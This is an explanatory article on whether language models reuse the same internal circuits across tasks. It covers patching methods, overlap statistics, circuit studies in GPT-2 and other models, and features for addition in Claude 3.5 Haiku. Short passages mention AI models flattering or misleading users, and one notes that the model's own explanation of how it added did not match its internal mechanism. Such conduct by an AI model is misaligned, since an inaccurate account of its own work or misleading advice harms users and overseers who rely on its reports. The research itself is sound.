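# Shared and domain-specific reasoning in language models

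## What shared reasoning means and how it is measured

Shared reasoning means that a language model uses the same internal mechanisms to handle different kinds of problems. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The same network does arithmetic, translates, writes code and judges whether a remark was rude. It might use one general set of mechanisms for all of these tasks or many separate ones. Nobody designs these mechanisms by hand. They form during training, so researchers have to look inside the trained network to find out which it uses, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers also gather evidence by training a model on one kind of problem and testing it on another.

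### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the running vector as a shared channel, called the residual stream, that each part of a layer takes as input and adds its result to. Because the results add up, a part in layer 3 can directly affect a part in layer 20. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

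Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. To continue "The keys on the table", for instance, the model has to carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the verb will go. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It maps the vector to several thousand hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's total, and combines the results into a vector that it adds to the stream.

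A component is one attention head or one MLP block, and a neuron is far smaller. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 36 × 33 = 1,188 components. The five models that Li and Subramani compare have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Large components play many unrelated roles, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing*, and single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers train auxiliary networks. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and a transcoder does something similar while imitating what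 an MLP block computes. These items are called features, and many of them match something a person can name, such as "inside an acronym". A direction is simpler. It is a line in the space of a model's activations along which some property varies. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that causes a given behaviour. The parts may be components, neurons or features, and the choice affects the results considerably.

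### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token over a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of written answers, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

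Transfer is an improvement or decline in a model's performance in one domain caused by training in another. Most transfer experiments fine-tune a pretrained model, so any mechanisms two tasks share may already exist before the experiment starts. Fine-tuning may strengthen those mechanisms, leave them unchanged, or teach the model to do the task without them.

### Same parts, same procedure, transfer

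Researchers who say that two tasks share reasoning may mean that the model uses the same parts for both, that it follows the same procedure (the same steps from question to answer), or that training on one task changes performance on the other. None of these implies another.

Two tasks can use the same parts of a model without using the same procedure, or the same procedure without the same parts, and neither guarantees that training on one task improves the other. Suppose a model can sort dates chronologically and names alphabetically. It might use the same fifty neurons for both tasks, which compare quantities when the input is dates and letters when it is names. Or it might sort both by swapping neighbouring items that are out of order, but have a separate copy of this routine for each task in different layers. Training on dates could then improve one copy and leave the other unchanged.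 Even if the tasks share neurons, training on dates may change only those that convert "March" to 3. A higher score on names also doesn't prove that the model sorts names better. If the program that marks the names task accepts only a bare list, training on dates can raise the score by teaching the model to answer in that format.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, decoded the output of single attention heads into words. They found that two tasks shared a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its output differed between them. The head gave words like "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital, and words like "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

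The opposite case comes from models that accept pictures as well as text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three such models five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version, such as counting bananas in a photograph and counting the word "banana" in a list. The circuits for the two versions shared only 18% of their parts on average. Swapping the pieces that handle the question, or the pieces that produce the answer, between the two circuits did little harm to performance, so those pieces do much the same job with largely different parts. Swapping the pieces that handle the picture or the list harmed performance seriously. Two tasks can evidently share a procedure at some stages and not at others.

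Training a model on one task does not always help it with another task that relies on the same parts of the model. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. When two tasks of different types relied on many of the same parts, training on one could lower the score on the other. They also found that the layers that changed most during fine-tuning were mostly not the ones containing the important parts, which may partly explain the lower scores.

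Transfer without shared reasoning is the easiest of these cases to misidentify. *LogicSkills* (2026) trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical notation and to construct counterexamples. Both skills should help in judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, yet the model's score on that task fell by about 15 percentage points. The model had carried over the layout of its training answers and now wrote long derivations that it didn't finish, so the share of responses that reached an answer dropped from 97.3% to 61.0%. Among the responses that did reach one, accuracy was almost unchanged. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports a stranger case, in which a student model learned only from a specialised teacher's one-token replies to prompts unrelated to the teacher's speciality. Across seven target tasks, including coding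 and reading comprehension, the student gained between 0.8 and 5.0 points over a control that learned from shuffled replies.

### Four senses of "domain"

A domain is a class of problems, but studies define these classes differently. They may group problems by subject (medicine or history), kind of reasoning (arithmetic or judging what someone feels), language, or the format of the question or answer. Two problems can therefore share a domain under one definition but not another. For example, "132 − 129 =" and the same problem written in words require the same kind of reasoning but differ in format. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat them as separate tasks within one domain.

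Answer format can determine whether a skill appears to transfer. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) covers models that learned one skill under each of four answer formats. In the clearest case, judging whether one sentence follows from another, training raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in the format used for training and by almost nothing in the other three. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026), gains in reasoning about time were largely limited to the dataset used for training, and training on one set of calendar and clock arithmetic lowered scores on a different benchmark by about 3 points. A failure to transfer between medicine and law might therefore be due mostly to differences in format or dataset rather than in subject matter.

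### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers test what a part of a model causes by changing its activity and observing the output. Activation patching does this with two inputs that differ in one respect and have different right answers, such as "The keys on the table", which should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table", which should be followed by "is". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs. The first two record the model's activity on the original input and on the alternative. In the third, the researcher feeds in one of the two inputs again, replaces the activity of a single part with its value from the other input's run, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Researchers typically measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

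Patching works in both directions. Putting the alternative value into the original run tests whether the part is necessary for "are" to keep its lead. Putting the original value into the alternative run tests whether the part is sufficient to bring "are" back. The two tests can give different results. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), disturbing the activity at the position of the final question disrupted the task in 53% to 100% of cases across the early and middle layers, but transplanting the activity at that position into another prompt never transferred the task.

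Ablation switches off part of a model, or a whole circuit, to see how performance changes. Researchers do this by setting the activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on the alternative input. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. A part's activity may never be zero in ordinary operation, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value. Removing enough parts of any kind will also hurt a model, so a sound test compares the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size, or another task's circuit. If a model loses 40 points on dates without its dates circuit and 35 without its translation circuit, the dates circuit has a specificity of only 5 points.

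Patching parts one at a time costs one run per part, which is slow for a thousand components and hopeless for several hundred thousand neurons over a thousand prompts. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. For each part it computes

score = (activation on the original input − activation on the alternative input) × gradient of the task measure

where the gradient states how much the measure would change per small nudge to that part's activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the score of every part on a pair of prompts, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP*. Suppose that a neuron has activation 3 on "keys" and 1 on "key", and that the gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so the estimate is that swapping the neuron's value would cut the lead of "are" by 0.4.

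A neuron with activation 5 on both inputs and a gradient of 2 gets a score of (5 − 5) × 2 = 0. Exact activation patching also gives zero, because it replaces the activation with the same value. Yet the model may fail completely if an experimenter sets that neuron to zero. A circuit found by either method contains the parts that respond to the difference between two inputs and pass it on to the answer. It leaves out parts that behave identically on both inputs, such as whatever recognises the text as English, even if every task depends on them. How much two circuits overlap therefore depends partly on which inputs the researchers chose to contrast.

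The estimate also assumes that the output changes in proportion to changes in a part, which is often untrue of networks. In an early test, reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and exact effects (R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on the five most important parts in fourteen combinations of model and task, and found that it ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. One attention head with a known role ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by the estimate. The errors tend to be concentrated in a few parts. In GPT-2, four parts accounted for 80% of the total error, according to Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. A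 common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and careful researchers then ablate the parts they have found.

### Overlap and chance

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two tasks' circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, if two circuits have 10 parts each and share 4, they contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different parts, so their overlap is 4/16 = 0.25.

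Whether an overlap of 0.25 is high depends on how large the sets are relative to the total number of units. Suppose two sets are drawn at random, each containing a fraction p of all N units. A unit is in both sets with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the sets share about p²N units and together cover about (2p − p²)N. Dividing the first number by the second gives the overlap expected by chance, p/(2 − p). Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, written for ecologists who test whether two species occur on the same islands more often than expected by chance.

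| Units in the model | Fraction in each circuit of 10 | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |

An overlap of 0.25 is below chance in the top row and about five hundred times chance in the bottom row. Nikankin and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the chance level from the overlap and dividing by one minus the chance level, which turns 0.25 into about 0.21 in the middle row. The correction still treats every unit as equally likely to enter a circuit, which is doubtful for components. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found that a core set of MLP blocks recurs in circuits for quite different tasks. They recommend also testing how well one task's circuit performs the other task.

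Even when two circuits overlap well above chance, the overlap is only weak evidence that they carry out the same procedure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. Pairs in which neither circuit worked for the other variant had a median overlap of 0.45, against 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Low overlap is also weak evidence that procedures differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens worked broadly for the others. The same tests did detect a difference in small models whose two rules used separate components. Circuit searches seem to often return just one of several circuits that would work for the task.

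### Abilities and dispositions

Developers can test a model for honesty or dangerous advice in only some domains, so alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, need to know whether behaviour in one domain carries over to others. Findings about shared abilities do not settle this, because an ability is something a model can do, such as add or follow an argument, while a disposition is something it tends to do, such as admit a mistake or flatter the user. Evidence that a model adds with the same neurons in physics and accounting does not show that it will report the result honestly in both. Nor does the spread of a bad habit from one domain to another show that the model reasons about both in the same way, since it could mislead people about medicine and money while using separate circuits for the two subjects.

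## One circuit for two tasks in GPT-2, and a later test with six tasks

The first circuit studies explained one task at a time. If a model had a separate circuit for every task, the circuits together would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for evidence against that possibility in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. They compared two tasks that differ in wording and subject matter, and found that the model used mostly the same heads for both. In this section, a domain is a single task of this kind.

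### Finding the missing name

The first task is to continue a text that names two people and then repeats one of the names. In one example, Matthew and Robert are at school, and the text stops after "Robert gave a ring to", so the right answer is "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in all 1,000 sentences tested. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues later found the same kinds of heads in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

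Merullo and colleagues used path patching, a refinement of activation patching. In ordinary patching, every later part of the model recomputes after a head is patched, so the head's effect on the answer may come entirely through other heads. Path patching holds the later parts at their old values, except for the part whose response the researcher wants to measure. The search starts with the heads that directly change the final logits, moves back to the heads that change what those heads attend to, and continues towards the input. Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute, so their circuits for the two tasks contain no MLP blocks, which affects the comparison with later work.

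The circuit begins with heads that respond to the second "Robert". A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of it. An induction head attends to the token just after the earlier copy. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the induction head attends from the second "A" to "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. It can find "B" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at the position of "B", that "A" came just before. Together these two heads can continue almost any repeated pattern, including a string of random words. In the name task, they mark "Robert" as a name that has already occurred.

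Three inhibition heads, in layers 12 and 13, carry this mark to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. There, a group of mover heads attends to the names and raises the logit of whichever name receives the most attention. The inhibition heads reduce the attention that "Robert" receives, so "Matthew" receives the most. Another head, the negative mover head, attends to "Robert" and lowers its logit directly. This head had the largest direct effect on the answer of any head.

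### Picking a colour with mostly the same heads

In the second task, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The circuit starts and ends much as before. Duplicate-token and induction heads link the two mentions of "pencil", and mover heads attend to the colour words and copy one of them into the answer. It differs in the middle, where three content-gatherer heads in layers 11 and 12 carry information about the object in question to the end of the prompt, steering the mover heads towards "blue". A repeated word marks the option to avoid in the name task but the option to choose in the colour task. When Merullo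 and colleagues stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly the level of guessing. It stayed at 49.9% when they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from those layers.

| Stage | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Link repeated words | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads |
| Carry the result to the end of the prompt | Three inhibition heads | Three content-gatherer heads |
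| Copy an answer | Mover heads | Mostly the same heads |
| Lower the score of a wrong answer | One negative mover head | The same head, almost inactive |

At a threshold of the 2% most important heads, the two circuits share 25 heads. The name circuit has four others (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and the colour circuit has three (the content gatherers). The overlap is 25/(25 + 4 + 3) = 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of this size, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would overlap by about 4%.

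Unrelated tasks make a stricter comparison than random sets, since some heads may be useful for almost any task. One unrelated task, the "greater-than" task, is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In GPT-2 Small, its circuit shares essentially nothing with the name circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, the name circuit contains 3 of its 18 parts and the colour circuit contains 4. These fractions somewhat understate the overlap, because 9 of the 18 parts are MLP blocks, which the searches on the other two tasks left out. Of the 9 heads, a third or more also appear in each of the other circuits. A circuit for naming capital cities has 7 heads, 4 of which are mover heads that the name and colour tasks also use. Even so, the heads in these unrelated pairs of circuits overlap by only 9% to 13%, far below 78%.

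Merullo and colleagues had already studied the colour task and picked it because it seemed to call for a similar strategy, so that figure does not estimate how much two tasks usually share. The overlap also did not persist in bigger models. In a preliminary analysis, they listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Most of the top heads in both models were still mover heads, and several in GPT-2 XL could copy an answer in either task, even though they were among the most important heads in only one. A larger model seems to have more heads that can do the same job, so it can use different heads to follow a similar procedure in each task.

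### Redirecting four heads

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task, but they do not help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they reduce the mover heads' attention to the right colour as well as the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from another prompt, the right answer's lead grew by 1% to 3%.

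They then forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to redirect the heads. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers is bound to help, and redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The mover heads, which the researchers did not alter, provide better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points, and their contribution to the right answer's score roughly tripled. The negative mover head is in layer 19, after the most important mover heads, so the drop in their attention to the wrong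 colours must come from the inhibition heads. Redirecting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%.

The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as for names. But the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium uses the connection when it answers colour questions unaided, and the low initial accuracy suggests that it mostly fails to. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object matters arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use, because the content-gatherer heads are in about the same layers.

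### Consistency and specificity

A part that appears in two circuits may do something specific to those two tasks or something every task requires, and overlap alone doesn't show which. In May 2026 Li and Subramani published a test designed to distinguish these cases, which they later revised. It covers six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice version of the colour task, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models tested are two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3-4B.

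Li and Subramani scored every part of the model on each of 1,000 examples of a task and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consists of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once for whole components and once for the neurons inside MLP blocks. They used two scoring methods: attribution patching with averaged gradients, and relevance patching, which changes the rules for computing the gradient to approximate exact patching more closely.

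The consistency test measures how much of a single example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. If the model needs 70 components to add 47 and 63, and 60 of them are in the addition task's circuit, reuse for that example is 60/70, or 86%. The specificity test removes circuits and measures accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed.

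| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse across examples | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Averaged gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made of whole components, a model uses much the same components from one sum to the next, but removing the addition circuit harms addition hardly more than removing the circuit for science questions does. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks, but most of the neurons that matter for one example do not matter for the next. Setting activity to its average instead of zero gives similar gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

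The gap of 5.4 points is an average across five models. It is about 13 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. The component circuits from relevance patching also have less effect on accuracy. Removing one lowers accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and composition, but the difference is only 11% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 56% for the circuits from averaged gradients. A circuit that has little effect on its task can't have a large specificity gap, so the low figures for relevance patching are weaker evidence that the circuits are general-purpose.

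Few neurons recur from sum to sum, but removing those that do lowers accuracy more than the random control does, under either scoring method. The difference is about half of the original accuracy. Low reuse therefore does not mean that a model solves each sum in a completely new way. A small stable group of neurons may work alongside a much larger group that varies with the input. Some of the variation may also be error in the scores, since there are many neurons and each has a small effect.

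### Why whole components overlap

Most of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belong to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these are MLP blocks. The model has 28 MLP blocks, so half of them appear in every circuit. Each block contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block but on different neurons within it. At the level of neurons, circuits for different tasks overlap by at most 0.19, except for the two science question sets, which come from the same benchmark and overlap by 0.35 to 0.56.

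The other three shared components are attention heads. One attends mostly to the marker that opens the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little on a given input. Another attends to the content of the problem: the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic, and the names in the name task. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the rest of the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels. The second head is a good candidate for real reuse, though of a very general kind. Most tasks require collecting the important words of a prompt, so two tasks that share this step may have little else in common.

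Some of the overlap in the Gemma models follows from counting. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and the top 10% for a typical example consists of 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. But this cannot explain the results for the Llama models and Qwen3-4B, where attention heads make up at least half of the circuits and the specificity gaps under averaged gradients are still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

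Only addition clearly has its own components. Li and Subramani paired each task with every other and removed only the components that were in the first task's circuit but not the second's. For addition, this reduced the model's accuracy by 95% on sums and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining five tasks, removing these components hurt accuracy on other tasks at least about as much as on the task itself.

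The name task is an exception in the other direction. Its component circuit matters, but removing all the neurons in its neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. A likely reason is that a neuron circuit contains no attention heads, while the circuit that Merullo and colleagues described consists entirely of them. An additional experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, suggests another reason. Removing the 256 features that recurred across name sentences did no damage, but removing the most important features for each sentence separately made the right name more than 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that those that select the name differ between sentences. The same head could easily move "Matthew" in one sentence and "Alice" in the next by carrying different features.

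### The effect of unit size and search method

Whether two tasks share parts depends on the size of the parts. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested features, features behave much like neurons. They therefore do not seem to be a good compromise between whole components, which mix many functions, and neurons, which rarely recur. Average reuse across examples is 17% for features and 9% for neurons, while components reach at least 91% on every task. Removing a task's own feature circuit lowers its accuracy more than removing another task's does, by 28% of the original accuracy. The gap is 30% for neurons, and there is no difference for components.

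The search method matters just as much. When Li and Subramani applied their two scoring methods to the same task, the component circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average. When they applied averaged gradients to two different tasks, the circuits overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Both methods show the same broad contrast between components and neurons, but a list of components from either one is poor evidence about which parts a task uses.

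Even a single method gives different circuits when researchers repeat the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits for a copying task looked specialised but did the same work, ran each search three times using different words of similar frequency. The repeated circuits shared 79% of their connections in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and 39% in the largest, Pythia-1.4B. An overlap of 0.4 between two tasks could therefore be as high as the overlap between two searches on one task. The connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, which make up the standard copying mechanism, were much more stable, with 85% to 100% of them appearing in the circuits for every group of words.

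A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. They can preserve everything that a selected component sends to the rest of the model, or only the connections that the search picked out. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that preserving everything can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with preserving only the selected connections. Even when two tasks use the same head, they may use different connections from it.

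### Testing shared parts by their function

Li and Subramani argue that the GPT-2 study and two later ones inferred a shared algorithm from shared components without ruling out that every task needs those components. The criticism applies to the 78% figure, because Merullo and colleagues did not test whether removing the name circuit damages the colour task more than an unrelated task. Some of the 25 shared heads, especially the induction heads, probably serve many tasks.

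The criticism has less force against the rest of their case. MLP blocks account for much of the overlap in the 2026 circuits, and the 2023 circuits leave them out. The unrelated greater-than and capital-city tasks also shared far fewer heads, which is a rough check on specificity. Most importantly, Merullo and colleagues tested what the inhibition heads do by redirecting them. They predicted from the name task how the mover heads would respond to colours, and the prediction held. The evidence for a shared connection between inhibition and mover heads therefore survives, at least in GPT-2 Medium. But one hand-picked pair of tasks does not support the broader suggestion that a small stock of such mechanisms explains most of a model's behaviour.

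The second study that Li and Subramani mention, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023), includes a stronger test of specificity than they acknowledge. It examined how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. In the circuits for all three tasks, one head attends between neighbouring members of the sequence, another passes this information to the end of the prompt, and a third attends to the latest member and promotes what comes next. An MLP block in layer 9 then seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member.

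Lan and colleagues tested each circuit alone by replacing the activity of every other part of the model with values from scrambled sequences. The scores below are the right answer's lead over the last item in the prompt, as a percentage of its lead in the intact model.

| Circuit left intact | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
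| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Name task | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The sequence circuits work at least partly on one another's tasks, and the name circuit fails on all three. A score above 100% means that some of the missing parts had been pushing the model away from the right answer. The name circuit in this test included all 12 of the model's MLP blocks and 26 heads, so its failure shows that the MLP blocks alone are not enough and that the heads in the sequence circuits contribute something the name circuit lacks. This is good evidence that the related tasks share a mechanism that the unrelated task does not use.

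The shared mechanism treats months somewhat differently from numbers. Given "six", the head that promotes the next item favours words such as "seventh" and "seven", but given "August", it favours "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September". Lan and colleagues speculate that the model converts a month to its position in the sequence and later converts the result back.

Their evidence that arithmetic uses the same mechanism is weaker. In Llama-2-7B, removing the 80 to 90 heads of a sequence circuit ruined 92% to 100% of the two-digit additions and subtractions tested, while removing 100 random heads ruined 20% to 33%. Random heads are the wrong comparison, because a circuit for any task might contain heads that arithmetic also needs. The same reservation applies to a more recent experiment by Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They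 chose eight heads in Pythia-410M by their response to counts of repeated letters, then switched them off while the model judged which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 when random heads from the same layers were switched off. The chosen heads evidently matter beyond the artificial repeated-letter prompts, but they might matter for many other tasks too.

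The remaining study, *Circuit Compositions*, tests whether circuits can be combined. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer with 58 million weights to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying them, reversing them or swapping their first and last symbols. For each operation, they searched for a circuit, a small set of neuron-level activations that could reproduce the model's output. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. But the circuits are large. The biggest contains 39% of the available activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.24.

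In this case, testing a circuit on other operations is more informative than measuring its overlap with other circuits. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string had some of the highest overlaps, 0.36 to 0.42, but did comparatively badly on one another's tasks. The circuit for repeating a string twice could also copy it once, with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat. Performance scores can also mislead. On the swapping task, the copying circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model's output, because swapping leaves most of a string unchanged. It scored only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers.

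Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one. The clearest success was the "echo" operation, which copies a string and adds its last symbol again. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could do this alone, but merging them gave 78% accuracy. Some mergers weakened the original skills. The merged swapping and reversing circuits reversed strings with 45% accuracy, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that merging may simply shift the model's activity towards a task it can already do. If so, the 78% accuracy need not mean that the model itself builds echoing out of repeating and reversing.

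## Addition in sums, tables, citations and words

The tasks in the previous section differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what a shared part contributes to each. Addition is easier to compare across settings because the operation stays the same. A model may have to add 6 and 9 to answer a sum, fill in a table or date a journal article. In this section, a domain is the setting or format in which an addition appears.

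### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They trained a transcoder to split the model's MLP activity into features, then drew a graph of how the features active on this prompt influence one another and the answer. To find out what each feature responds to, they measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

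The model estimates the size of the total and works out its last digit in parallel. On the first pathway, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding that pair of endings, which the researchers call a lookup-table feature. This in turn activates a feature for totals ending in 5. Together, the two pathways produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model doesn't seem to need an explicit carry, because the rough total already settles the tens digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

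The lookup step follows from how features work. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs is above zero. If it reads two numbers a and b directly, that sum has the form g(a) + h(b), and for any functions g and h

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which total 4 and 6. A single feature therefore cannot detect a total of 5 directly from the two numbers. The model first needs features for particular combinations of numbers, and a later feature can then be active for all the combinations that have the same total.

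The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of groups of features. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway broke down, the size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, but 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the graph leaves something out.

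### The same feature in tables and citations

The 6-and-9 lookup feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a table of astronomical measurements with start and end times. The earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the next began at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. Another is a business table whose cost column rises by roughly $9,000 a month, from $26,880 to $35,820. A third is a list of references that includes an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960 and a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

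The graph for the citation contains five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums. They work with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. To check that the lookup feature affects the year, the researchers replaced it with the lookup feature for two numbers ending in 9. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as 9 + 9 = 18 implies. The researchers had worked out what both features do from plain sums, and this correctly predicted the effect of the swap in a citation.

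A sum can also be an intermediate step. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27, but it must first compute 9 without writing it. The graph contains lookup features for 4 + 5 that raise the logit of "9", as they would for a plain sum. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the lookup features also activate features that use 9 as an input to the next step, and these lead to 27. The lookup features can therefore stay the same across expressions, while features for the type of expression determine how their result is used.

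These are selected examples from one model. The researchers found the tables and citations by looking at texts on which the feature was already active, so the examples don't show how often the model adds in some other way. The study also doesn't explain how the model recognises that a journal's volume number requires an addition, or how it selects the two numbers. Its method takes the attention patterns as given, and much of that selection probably happens in attention. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) partly answers this for word problems. It found that, in models of up to 12 billion weights, an early stage represents which operation the problem needs and a later stage carries it out. When the models had to answer without writing out any steps, they were better at the first stage than at the second.

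### Months, weekdays and hours

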